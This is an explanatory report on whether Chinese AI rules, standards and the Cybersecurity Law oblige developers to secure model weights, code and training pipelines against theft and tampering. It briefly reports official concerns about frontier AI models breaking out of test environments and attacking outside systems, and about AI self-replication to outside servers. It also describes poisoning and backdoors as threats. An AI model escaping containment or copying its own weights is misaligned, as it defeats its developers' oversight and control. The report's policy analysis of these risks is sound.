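# Do Chinese AI rules require developers to protect model weights, source code and training pipelines?

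## What has to be protected, and which Chinese rules can bind a developer

China has no general AI law and regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules. Three national laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, form the base. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of public AI services, has added rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes and other synthetic media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace much of this regulation to the Communist Party's concern with what the public reads and watches, and describe how Beijing put off a comprehensive AI law and amended its existing rules step by step instead.

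Anyone who steals a finished model can run it without the developer's safeguards and without having paid to train it. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research organisation, reviewed AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and China, including whether it requires developers to prevent such theft. It found that China's AI-specific regulations largely repeat the data-protection duties of earlier laws and extend them to training data. It found no "specific requirements for the cybersecurity of frontier AI models" in them, such as requirements to protect model weights and codebases. In support, it listed two articles from the rules on synthetic media and four from those on generative AI.

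That finding covers only AI-specific rules as they stood in 2024, and it treats the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law mainly as privacy statutes. It does not settle whether a general duty to secure networks or data also applies to model weights, and it does not cover theft or export control law.

### What a thief gains

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They hold the abilities that the developer paid for in data, research and computing time. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND put the cost of running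 a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are for an older generation of models.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during or after training. Developers keep many of them so that a run can resume after a failure. An early checkpoint gives a thief a weaker model, but one from just before safety training could be more attractive than the finished model because it has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Keeping many checkpoints also gives an attacker more places to look. RAND lists extra, less well guarded copies of sensitive data as one route to theft, and a forgotten checkpoint on a research server would be such a copy.

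Source code and the training pipeline (the data processing, code, settings and computing cluster that produce a model) are valuable to a thief for a different reason than weights are. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, whereas stolen methods let the thief build more models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published would have gained no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a training method, but one without them can still sell it to someone who has them.

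Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few servers, and most staff can work without reading the whole file. Code is kept on laptops and in shared documents, and the reasoning behind it is in people's heads. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the field's most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A legal duty that covers stored files would therefore protect weights fairly completely but methods only in part.

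### Four ways to lose them

**Outside intrusion** is the familiar threat. RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including through insiders and distillation, and grouped them into nine categories. The methods available to outsiders range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromising suppliers and physically breaking in. RAND found evidence that the vast majority of the 38 had been used in the real world. It also noted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

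**Insiders** already have the access an intruder would have to gain. They may act for money or under threat, and a hostile intelligence service can also get someone hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Training methods can also leak without malice, for example when an employee reveals a secret in a conference talk.

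**Distillation** means training a model on another model's outputs, which a copyist can collect by opening accounts on a public interface and sending large numbers of questions. This transfers abilities without the weights leaving the developer's servers, so encrypting the weights does not prevent it. Reports of industrial-scale distillation, such as The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, concern Chinese copying of American models, but a Chinese developer with a public chatbot is also vulnerable. The defences are limits on accounts and monitoring for unusual patterns of use, and a legal duty to secure stored data would not obviously require either.

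**Tampering during training** differs from the other threats because the attacker does not take the developer's files. An attacker who alters the training data, the code or a ready-made component can plant a flaw in the finished model. This is commonly called poisoning, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists it among the attacks that exploit AI's dependence on data and learning. RAND left it out of its 2024 list because it is seldom part of a theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) names theft and manipulation as separate risks, and its security goals include both the confidentiality of weights (nobody copies them) and their integrity (nobody alters them). A Chinese rule against poisoned training data may therefore do nothing to stop someone copying the finished model.

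Deliberate release differs from all of these because the owner consents. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, usually under a licence that sets out what users may do. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that Z.ai cannot see or influence how people use it afterwards. The danger to the public may be much the same as after a theft, but RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. Open releases are significant in China, where they have continued despite repeated speculation that the government would stop them, as *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes. A duty to keep weights secret can apply only to closed models and models not yet released. Even a company that publishes every finished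 model still has unreleased checkpoints, code and data to protect.

### What each rank of rule can compel

Chinese authorities publish many kinds of text about AI, and their force differs greatly, though English-language coverage often calls them all "regulations". The National People's Congress, the national legislature, sets out the order of rank in its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) and the power to punish in its *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). Under a separate Standardization Law, companies must comply with mandatory standards but may choose whether to follow recommended ones.

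| Rank | Who issues it | What it can demand | What administrative penalty it can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | New duties | Any kind, including detention |
| State Council regulation | The State Council (China's cabinet) | Duties that carry out a law or fall within the cabinet's own powers | Any kind except limits on personal freedom, and within the range of any penalty already in a law |
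| Ministry rule | Ministries and other central agencies, alone or jointly | Duties with a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order | Details of penalties in higher texts; where no law or regulation exists, only warnings, public criticism and capped fines |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Compliance with technical requirements | None of its own; a law or regulation must supply it |
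| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Nothing, unless a binding rule or a contract adopts it | None |
| Framework | Regulators or expert committees | Nothing | None |
| Draft | Any of these bodies | Nothing before adoption | None |

Provinces and cities can legislate as well, below the national laws and State Council regulations.

Ministry rules matter most for AI because the CAC's AI regulations sit at that rank. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not increase companies' obligations unless a law or a State Council text gives it grounds to do so. To order developers to encrypt their weights, the CAC would therefore have to tie the order to an existing duty in a higher-ranking text, such as the general duty to keep networks secure. That seems feasible, though a company could dispute how far the higher duty extends. The list of bodies that may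 issue ministry rules originally covered cabinet-level departments and agencies directly under the State Council with administrative functions. The 2023 amendment, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) analysed in draft, added bodies that a law designates.

Under Article 16 of the penalty law, official documents below the rank of a rule cannot create administrative penalties. A standard or framework therefore cannot carry a fine of its own, even if it gives detailed, firmly worded advice on protecting weights. Article 5 rules out penalties based on unpublished provisions, which is relevant to the informal pressure that Chinese AI companies appear to face. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that some staff of the developer DeepSeek surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. A company may well obey an informal instruction of this kind,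 and doing so may improve security more than many published rules do, but an agency could not fine a developer based on an unpublished instruction alone.

### Who regulates what

The CAC began as a regulator of online content and expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms. It leads on AI services for the public and keeps the registry in which providers file their algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, coordinates AI policy with economic aims and was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 generative AI rules, after the CAC. According to Compliance Week, the commission ordered Meta in April 2026 to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, after a national-security review. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the national AI plan of 2017 but has since lost influence to the CAC.

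Other agencies regulate developers through more general powers. The Ministry of Public Security runs the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which grades networks from 1 to 5 and sets security controls for each grade. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export control. Compliance Week reports that MOFCOM met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in 2026 about restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, but so far this is only a reported meeting, not a rule. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes technical documents that have given developers a clearer idea of how to comply with the CAC's rules.

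The theft of a model could fall to several of these departments at once. Copying weights from a training cluster breaches network security and may also be a data incident, and MOFCOM might get involved if the copy went abroad. When a matter falls under the powers of two or more departments, the Legislation Law calls for a State Council regulation or a joint rule, so a thorough duty to protect weights would probably need one or the other.

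### A test for each text, and an example

Whether a given text obliges a developer to protect its model depends on four things:

- **The asset.** Does the text cover weights, code or the pipeline, or only personal data and training data?
- **The person bound.** A rule for providers of public services may not reach a laboratory that trains a model and shows it to nobody.
- **The measure.** "Take necessary measures" leaves nearly everything to the developer. Much more exact wording is possible: detailed benchmarks for weight security exist, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have written one against the most capable state attackers.
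- **The penalty.** What can an authority do to a developer that ignores the text, and does the penalty follow from poor security itself or only from the harm after a breach?

The texts fall into three groups. A *specific duty* is a binding rule that names weights, model code or the training pipeline and requires their protection. An order to encrypt every checkpoint would be one. A *general duty* is a binding security rule for networks or data that covers weights or code without naming them, such as an order to every network operator to prevent data theft. *Guidance* is a recommended standard or framework that carries no penalty of its own. Convergence Analysis said that China's AI rules contained no specific duty. Its separate argument, that laboratories protect their models anyway, is about whether such a duty is needed.

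This example applies the test to an invented Chinese company that runs a public chatbot on a closed model. The company also has an unreleased successor with 2.2 trillion parameters (individual weights), trained on 40 trillion tokens. Only 60 billion parameters, a little under 3%, are active for each token the successor reads or writes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token, which puts the training run at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

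At two bytes per parameter, the successor's weights take up 4.4 terabytes. Using only a small share of the parameters for each token reduces the computation needed to run the model, but a thief would still need all of them for a working copy, because different tokens use different parts of the model. Copying the weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly ten hours, long enough for a monitoring system to detect the transfer, but they would also fit on one external hard drive. The training code, at some tens of thousands of lines, is a few megabytes and would cross the same connection in a fraction of a second.

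## What the AI regulations and AI security standards say about weights and code

Much of what China's AI rules call security is unrelated to theft. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a clause on *anquan* may deal with hackers, faulty products or politically forbidden content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the main national standard for generative AI services, came with an English title that begins "Basic security requirements". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, instead wrote "safety" in most places, because the standard focuses mainly on accidents and unforeseen problems and covers deliberate abuse or sabotage less. Because a clause can contain strict security language and still leave out weights and code, it makes sense to start the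 four-part test with the asset.

### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The CAC and three other agencies issued the oldest of these rules, the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022. They also cover chatbots, because the listed techniques include algorithms that generate content. Article 7 makes providers responsible for the security of their algorithms and requires them to set up systems for reviewing algorithms, vetting content, protecting data and personal information, and responding to security incidents. Article 8 adds regular reviews of algorithms, models and data. This is the closest the provisions come to mentioning weights, but the reviews are meant to find models that violate the law or ethics, for example by getting users addicted. A provider could therefore pass all of them without protecting its weights.

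Authorities can warn the provider and order it to correct the violation. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can impose a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000).

The provisions on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for synthetic media, followed in January 2023. They also cover text generation and question answering, so they apply to chatbots. Article 7 largely repeats the 2022 list and adds that providers must have "secure and controllable" technical safeguards, but does not specify which assets these must protect. Article 14 specifically requires service providers, and the companies that supply them with technology, to manage training data more strictly and take the measures necessary to keep it secure. The duty therefore also applies to a developer that only sells its model to other firms for use in their services.

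Article 14 protects very little of a model, however. The provisions define training data as the labelled or benchmark datasets that developers use to train machine-learning models. This definition does not cover weights, which are produced by training on such datasets, or the code used for training. The article also lets the company choose the "necessary measures", and the provisions refer to other laws for penalties. The State Council's network data regulations, which rank above the provisions, contain a similar duty for training data.

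A regulator could argue more broadly that a system for "data security" under Article 7 must cover every valuable file a provider holds, including weights. That argument depends on whether weights legally count as data, which is a question for the Data Security Law. Even if they do, Article 7 would add little, because it sets no standard for how well a provider must protect anything.

### The generative AI measures

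Convergence Analysis drew most of its evidence from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. The articles relevant to security are 7, 9, 11 and 17.

Article 7 covers pre-training and fine-tuning. It requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information and improve the quality of the data. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their services, must also come from lawful sources, so a company that built a chatbot on stolen weights would presumably breach the article. This is the only provision in the measures under which model theft has a consequence, and it applies to whoever uses the stolen copy. A developer does not breach Article 7 by leaving its weights unguarded.

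Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content and, where personal information is involved, as handlers of that information. In practice, this makes them answerable for what the model writes. Article 11 requires providers to protect users' inputs and usage records from leaks. They may not collect more personal information than they need or unlawfully pass these records to others. Article 11 would therefore apply to the theft of a provider's chat logs, but not its model weights.

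Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. It sets no technical requirements, but it gives recommended standards most of their force.

Article 19 of the measures lets inspectors require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The inspectors must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential, and the provisions of 2022 contain a similar clause. These rules place no express duty on the company to keep its own methods from leaking.

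Article 21 refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes for penalties. Where those statutes set no penalty, authorities can issue warnings or public criticism, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The April 2023 draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the agencies removed them from the final text.

### A model that nobody outside the company can use

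Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered such services to the public there. The measures therefore do not cover a laboratory without a public product or a company that serves only customers abroad.

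It is less clear whether the exemption covers the example company, because the company already runs a public chatbot. If the exemption applies to whole organisations, the company lost it for all its models when it launched the chatbot. If the measures apply service by service, they do not cover the unreleased successor while only employees use it. The opening words of Article 2 favour the second reading, since they tie the measures to the provision of a service. The drafting history also favours it. The April 2023 draft covered the research and development of products as well as their use, and the agencies narrowed it after the comment period, apparently to exclude research.

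On either reading, the measures still affect training. Pre-training nearly always happens before launch, so a company that wants to release a model must be able to show at launch that its training data met the conditions of Article 7. Unlawful data in the successor can therefore cause the company trouble years after it collected the data. But no article of the measures requires a provider to disclose, at launch or afterwards, that somebody stole a copy of the model during development.

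The measures count a company as a provider if it offers its model through a programmable interface, which lets other firms' software query the model. It is debatable whether a pilot with a dozen business customers is a service "to the public". This has little practical effect on weight security, because the articles that would apply if it is do not protect weights.

### The rules of 2026 on human-like services and agents

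The CAC's measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect in July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and keep users company. The draft that the CAC published for comment in December 2025 contained unusually concrete security controls. It required providers to protect users' conversations with encryption, security audits and access control, which a developer would also use to guard weights. It also required safeguards against poisoning, tampering and leaks of training data. The final text may differ, but a rule about emotional reliance on chatbots is unlikely to have gained a clause on weights.

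In May 2026 the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. According to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries a Reuters report, developers are to guard against data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, and to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Poisoning and manipulation are forms of tampering, while system vulnerabilities are a broader category. Fixing vulnerabilities will also make theft harder as a side effect, but the policy as reported does not mention weights or code.

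The legal force of this text is also uncertain, because the Tribune's report calls it both "policy" and "rules". If the agencies issued it as an official document ranking below a ministry rule, it cannot create a penalty. The Tribune also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. That standard could become the first AI text with both technical detail and binding effect on the security of a developer's systems, but its reported subject is how agents behave. The CAC official quoted on this, Wang Lihong, raised concerns about frontier models breaking out of test environments and attacking outside systems, rather than about outsiders breaking in.

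### What the national standard requires

GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, comes closer to addressing model security than any of the regulations. It has a chapter on models, another on safeguards, and an appendix on how to test compliance with each clause. Six of the clauses are relevant to theft or tampering.

| Clause | What the provider does | What an assessor checks | Effect on theft |
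|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Separates the training environment from the inference environment | Whether physical or logical separation exists | Blocks a route from the public service to the training cluster |
| 5.1(b) | Regularly audits frameworks, code and other components | Written requirements and audit records | Closes holes that an intruder could use |
| 5.1(c) | Regularly inspects the model for backdoors | Detection method and records | None: the clause concerns tampering |
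| 5.3(a) | Monitors what users enter for malicious attacks, including data theft | Monitoring system and logs | May catch some copying through the public interface |
| 6.6 | Backs up data, models, frameworks and tools | Backup files, logs and recovery plans | None: backups create more copies to guard |
| 4.3.4 | Stores safety-annotation data in isolation (recommended only) | Whether isolation exists, as an optional item | Protects one small part of the pipeline |

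Clause 5.5 is the most useful of these. The provider must separate the inference environment, the servers that run the finished model for users, from the cluster that holds the training data, code and checkpoints, "to prevent security incidents such as data leakage and improper access". The inference environment constantly accepts input from unknown users, and an intruder who gets into it should not have easy access to the training cluster. Physical separation means using different machines that share no hardware. Logical separation can be much lighter, for example separate virtual networks or a list that restricts which machines may connect.

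The clause still leaves most routes to the weights open. Separation doesn't protect the weights of a deployed model, because they have to be on the inference servers, which are on the exposed side of the barrier. Employees with accounts on the training cluster are already behind the barrier. Whenever the company launches a model, it also has to move the weights from one environment to the other through a channel that no clause regulates. The standard doesn't limit how many employees may read the weights, and it doesn't require encrypted checkpoints, two-factor login or a record of who copied what. A strict assessor might read some of these requirements into "improper access", but the appendix only requires the assessor to check whether the separation exists.

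The audits in clause 5.1(b) treat code as a source of weakness. They focus on open-source frameworks, with the aim of "identifying and fixing security vulnerabilities". This is worth doing because unpatched software is one of the methods of theft in RAND's catalogue. But the clause does not require developers to keep their own code secret, and a company could fully comply with it for code that it publishes online.

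Clause 5.3(a) mentions data theft alongside injection attacks, in which a user slips hidden instructions to a model, and adversarial attacks, which use specially crafted input to cause errors. This suggests that the drafters had in mind users who get a model to reveal data. The clause could be read to cover distillation, but a distiller's questions are mostly ordinary and can be recognized only by their number and pattern. The standard sets no limit on the number of questions. Clause 6.5 provides for suspending service to users, but only those who keep entering illegal or unhealthy content.

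The stated focus of clause 6.6, on backups, is "business continuity", which is a very different aim from secrecy. The assessor confirms that backup files exist and that any faults have been repaired. Each backup of a 4.4-terabyte model is another complete set of weights, and poorly guarded copies are a known route to theft, so a provider can comply with the clause and make its weights easier to steal.

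Weight protection is a more pressing question for models that run on a user's own phone or car, because their weights leave the developer's premises by design. Clause 6.7 requires an on-device security module that screens generated content with keyword libraries, keeps safety logs and receives updates. The clause does not require the weights on the device to be encrypted or made harder to extract.

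The content tests are more specific than the clauses in the table, which set no numerical thresholds. The Standardization Administration of China requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords for these tests and a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of those risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The list of risks does not include theft of the provider's own model. It does include disclosing trade secrets, but this covers other parties' secrets that a model might reveal in its output.

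These controls predate the standard. Its drafters built it on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. That document already called for isolated training and inference environments, audits of code and frameworks, input monitoring, and backups, all under the heading of stable and continuous service. Convergence Analysis was right that the AI regulations of the time contained no specific requirement, but non-binding controls already gave models some incidental protection.

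A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, and another, GB/T 45674-2025, covers data annotation. Protecting this data helps a developer because a carefully cleaned dataset is expensive and a thief could train on it. It also makes poisoning harder. But both standards concern the inputs to training, so a company could follow the data standard fully and still have its trained model stolen.

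### How filing gives the standard force

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but it gains force from Article 17 of the generative AI measures, which requires an assessment without setting technical criteria for it. The standard provides such criteria. Its introduction says it supports filing and registration as well as testing and evaluation, and its scope clause recommends it as a reference for the authorities and outside assessors.

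In broad terms, a company that wants to launch a chatbot on its own model tests the service against the standard and writes an assessment report. It submits the report, along with its labelling rules, keyword lists and test questions, to the provincial office of the CAC. That office can test the service itself and return the application for changes before it goes to the national CAC. A company that builds on a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler registration. Providers wait for the outcome before launching to the public. A provider that ignored clause 5.5 would risk a delayed launch, which for most developers is worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

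This is real pressure, and it explains why developers treat a voluntary text as if it were compulsory, but it falls short of a legal duty to protect weights. No published rule obliges the CAC to reject an application because the training cluster is poorly separated, and officials concerned mainly with content may not examine the separation closely. The evidence consists largely of documents and records. Assessment also happens only at particular times. Clause 5.4 requires a mechanism for repeating the company's own assessment after important updates, but a provider whose security weakens between updates may hear nothing about it. If the CAC did reject an application solely over clause 5.5, the company could object that the clause is voluntary and that no higher-ranking text requires the separation, though few companies would want to argue this with their regulator.

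CSET is sceptical about enforcement for another reason. In its introduction to the translation, it says that fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models make it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. Remarks by Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's centre for data and technical support, support this doubt. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the website of China's national radio, he said that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails still had to be put in place. The standard, which requires providers to audit open-source components and check models for backdoors, had by then been in force for ten months.

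The drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, along with universities and state institutes. Companies rarely help write requirements they cannot meet, so the security clauses probably describe what large developers were already doing. Smaller firms may need to change more to meet them.

### Theft in the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which has no legal force, contains the clearest official acknowledgement that somebody might steal a model. It lists "risks of stealing and tampering" with "core algorithm information, including parameters, structures, and functions" among the dangers inherent in AI. That information includes the weights and the architecture, which are most of what a thief needs. The Framework also names methods of attack, including inversion attacks (working out a model's contents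 from its behaviour) and inserting backdoors, and the resulting harms, which include infringement of intellectual property and leaked business secrets.

The Framework's countermeasures for theft are poorly suited to the risk. A table at the end of the Framework matches each risk with countermeasures, and for theft it refers to a paragraph on secure development standards, under which developers should follow such standards in design, research, deployment and maintenance to remove security flaws and discriminatory tendencies and to make models more robust. Removing software flaws may keep some intruders out, but it does not deal with an employee who copies a checkpoint or with a stolen password. The table also assigns the whole group of model risks to two broader policies, research on explainability and a system for responsible development, and neither has much to do with theft.

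A better answer is in the Framework's guidelines for developers, under which developers should secure the training environment, "including cybersecurity configurations and data encryption measures". This is the only sentence in the Framework that applies the right kind of measure to the right asset, or at least to the place where the asset is. It also has a wider reach than the regulations, because it is addressed to everyone who develops models, whether or not they offer a public service. But it is very general. In the same document, TC260 advises users in government and critical sectors to adopt strong passwords and multi-factor authentication and to restrict access to data, and the guidelines for developers mention none of these measures.

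The Framework also proposed registering AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity and requiring them to have protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. Such a rule would cover a large unreleased model, but the Framework gave no threshold, and the proposal was a recommendation to the authorities. The Framework also listed self-replication by AI among future risks. If a model copied itself to an outside server, its weights would leave the company's defences, with much the same result as a theft. The table's countermeasure for this is emergency controls for AI in key sectors, which would come too late to stop the weights from leaving.

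TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes it in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* as the old structure with more detail in each section, a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The theft risk therefore probably stayed on the list. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a shift from a static list of risks to governance over the whole life cycle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, whose weights their owners have published. Version 2.0 neither restricts publication nor requires protection for closed models. Concern about abuse may eventually lead the state to restrict publication, and it would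 then have a stronger reason to require protection for the models that stay closed.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the guidance of the CAC, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the state news agency Xinhua's website. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) follows the same order as earlier versions, with chapters on inherent risks and the safeguards against them, and guidelines for the research and development of models. Model theft would belong in these chapters. The preface warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more capable, and that this is changing the balance between attack and defence. The warning applies equally to AI companies' own servers.

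The appendix on agents may be the most practical part for a developer. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, it says that every agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. Developers increasingly let agents write and run code on their clusters. An agent without permission to read the weights cannot copy them, even if an attacker hijacks it or it goes wrong. The appendix covers agents in general, so this benefit depends on the developer applying it to its own research systems.

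None of the three versions of the Framework can bind a developer, whatever they say about theft. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations. Guidance can lead to firmer requirements over time. OhmyNews describes the Framework feeding into national standards, which feed into industry rules and then company practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly updates partly by the CAC's wish to keep its influence over AI policy, and if that is right, more updates will follow. But the Framework has included the theft risk since September 2024, and the standard published seven months later did not treat it as a separate subject.

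### Drafts and newer standards

In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft for comment of *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), the general part of a guide to the secure use of AI applications. Two large banks, the National Health Commission's statistics centre and a transport information centre helped technology companies draft it. Judging by its title and drafters, the guide appears to be meant more for organisations that use AI than for those that train it. The secretariat issues practice guides in this series to publicise and explain standards. They rank below national standards, so even a strong clause on model files in the final version would be advisory.

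OhmyNews also mentions GB/Z 185-2026, which covers the identity of agents. "GB/Z" marks a technical guidance document, which is weaker than a recommended standard. Companies' own safety frameworks are no more binding. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the framework DeepSeek published in December 2026 concerns the conditions for releasing weights.

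China's 2025 labelling rules came with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, on how to mark AI-generated content. The authorities could also use a mandatory standard to set technical requirements for model security, but so far they have used this tool for labels, and agent safety is apparently next.

### The example company's two models

The deployed chatbot falls under all of the regulations that cover generated content. The company must protect its training data and its users' conversations, take responsibility for what the model writes, and assess and file the service. To get through the filing, it will in practice have separated its training and inference environments, audited its code, checked the model for backdoors, set up monitoring and made backups. These steps make theft somewhat harder. If an intruder still copies the weights from an inference server without touching personal information,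 the company has broken no clause in the AI regulations, because none of them covers weights. If the CAC found that the company had abandoned the separation after filing, it could order corrections or make the company's next filing difficult, but it would struggle to base a fine on the standard alone.

The answer for the successor depends partly on where the company trains it. If the company uses the same cluster it uses to develop the chatbot, clause 5.5 requires it to separate that cluster from the public servers, which incidentally protects the new checkpoints. If it uses a new cluster only for research, an assessor of the chatbot has no reason to look at it. The standard applies to the successor only when the company prepares its launch, by which time copies of the weights may have been on the cluster for months. Until then, the only AI-specific text that addresses the company as a developer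 is the Framework, which advises it to configure and encrypt the training environment. If someone copied all 4.4 terabytes a month before the company began its filing, the company would have violated no AI-specific rule, however carelessly it had stored them.

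## Applying general cybersecurity law to a training cluster

The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who builds, runs or uses a computer network in mainland China, including a laboratory with no product or customers. The generative AI measures cover only services for the public. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended text, which renumbers many articles.

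### Are weights "network data"?

Under Article 76, a network is a system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. The definition does not require an internet connection, so an offline training cluster is also a network. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over it. If a developer rents its cluster from a cloud provider, both can be operators.

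Article 23 contains the main security duty. Operators must guard their networks against interference, damage and unauthorised access, and "prevent network data from being leaked, stolen, or tampered with". They have to:

- set internal security rules and name the people responsible for security
- take technical measures against viruses, attacks and intrusions
- monitor the network, record incidents and keep the logs for at least six months
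- classify data, back up important data and use encryption
- carry out any further duties in laws and State Council regulations.

This protects a model only if the model counts as "network data", which Article 76 defines as "various types of electronic data collected, stored, transmitted, processed, and generated through networks". Weights seem to fit, because they are electronic files that the cluster generates during training, stores as checkpoints and later sends to inference servers. Source code and training data fit as well. On this reading, an operator that takes no reasonable steps to keep its checkpoints from being copied breaches Article 23, whether or not it has released the model.

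The broad reading, under which the definition covers weights and code, is the stronger one, though it is an inference from a definition written in 2016, before large language models existed as products. A developer could object that the definition joins its verbs with "and", so it covers only data to which all five apply, and nobody "collects" weights. But that would also exclude most ordinary business records. A developer could also argue that the law is really about users' information, but the law deals with user and personal information separately in Chapter IV, and Article 23 would add little if it meant only the same data. A better objection is that weights and code are parts of a program, whereas the law protects the information that programs handle. The definition doesn't support this distinction, because it covers electronic data on a network regardless of what the data is for.

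Article 23 therefore imposes a general duty that covers weights, code and the training pipeline. It applies to intrusion, copying by insiders and tampering. It is a poor fit for distillation, because a customer who collects a chatbot's answers received them with the company's permission. It also does not cover methods that employees know but have not recorded, and under Article 2 it does not apply to a cluster outside mainland China.

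The duty is much less clear about how well the operator must protect the data. Even the encryption clause is ambiguous. In the Chinese text, which Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* reproduces, the words for "important data" come directly before "backup and encryption" and may apply to both. A company could then argue that it needs to encrypt only important data, which the Data Security Law has since made a legal category. CSET's translation applies "important" only to the backups.

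### The new article on AI

The amendment also added Article 20, the first provision in the law to mention AI. It commits the state to support research into AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision. Its second paragraph supports the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article places no duty on developers, and none of the law's penalty articles refers to it.

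Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, notes that the article has no implementing mechanism and expects more specific rules or standards to follow. The CAC could cite its wording on security supervision as a basis for a rule on protecting models, but the existing duty in Article 23 would be a stronger basis.

### From grading to assessment

Under Article 23, operators must take their security measures "in accordance with the requirements" of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. The Ministry of Public Security and three other agencies set out the Scheme's procedure in administrative measures issued in 2007. Recommended standards give the details, mainly GB/T 22240-2020 on grading and GB/T 22239-2019 on controls. These standards have a firmer legal footing than the generative AI standard because a law requires operators to follow the Scheme, and the police and assessors use the standards to judge compliance.

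The operator first defines the system it will grade. Under GB/T 22240-2020, a system must have an identifiable organisation responsible for its security, a fairly independent business function and a set of connected resources, so a single server normally does not qualify. If the operator rents cloud computing, the provider grades the cloud platform and the operator grades the system it runs there.

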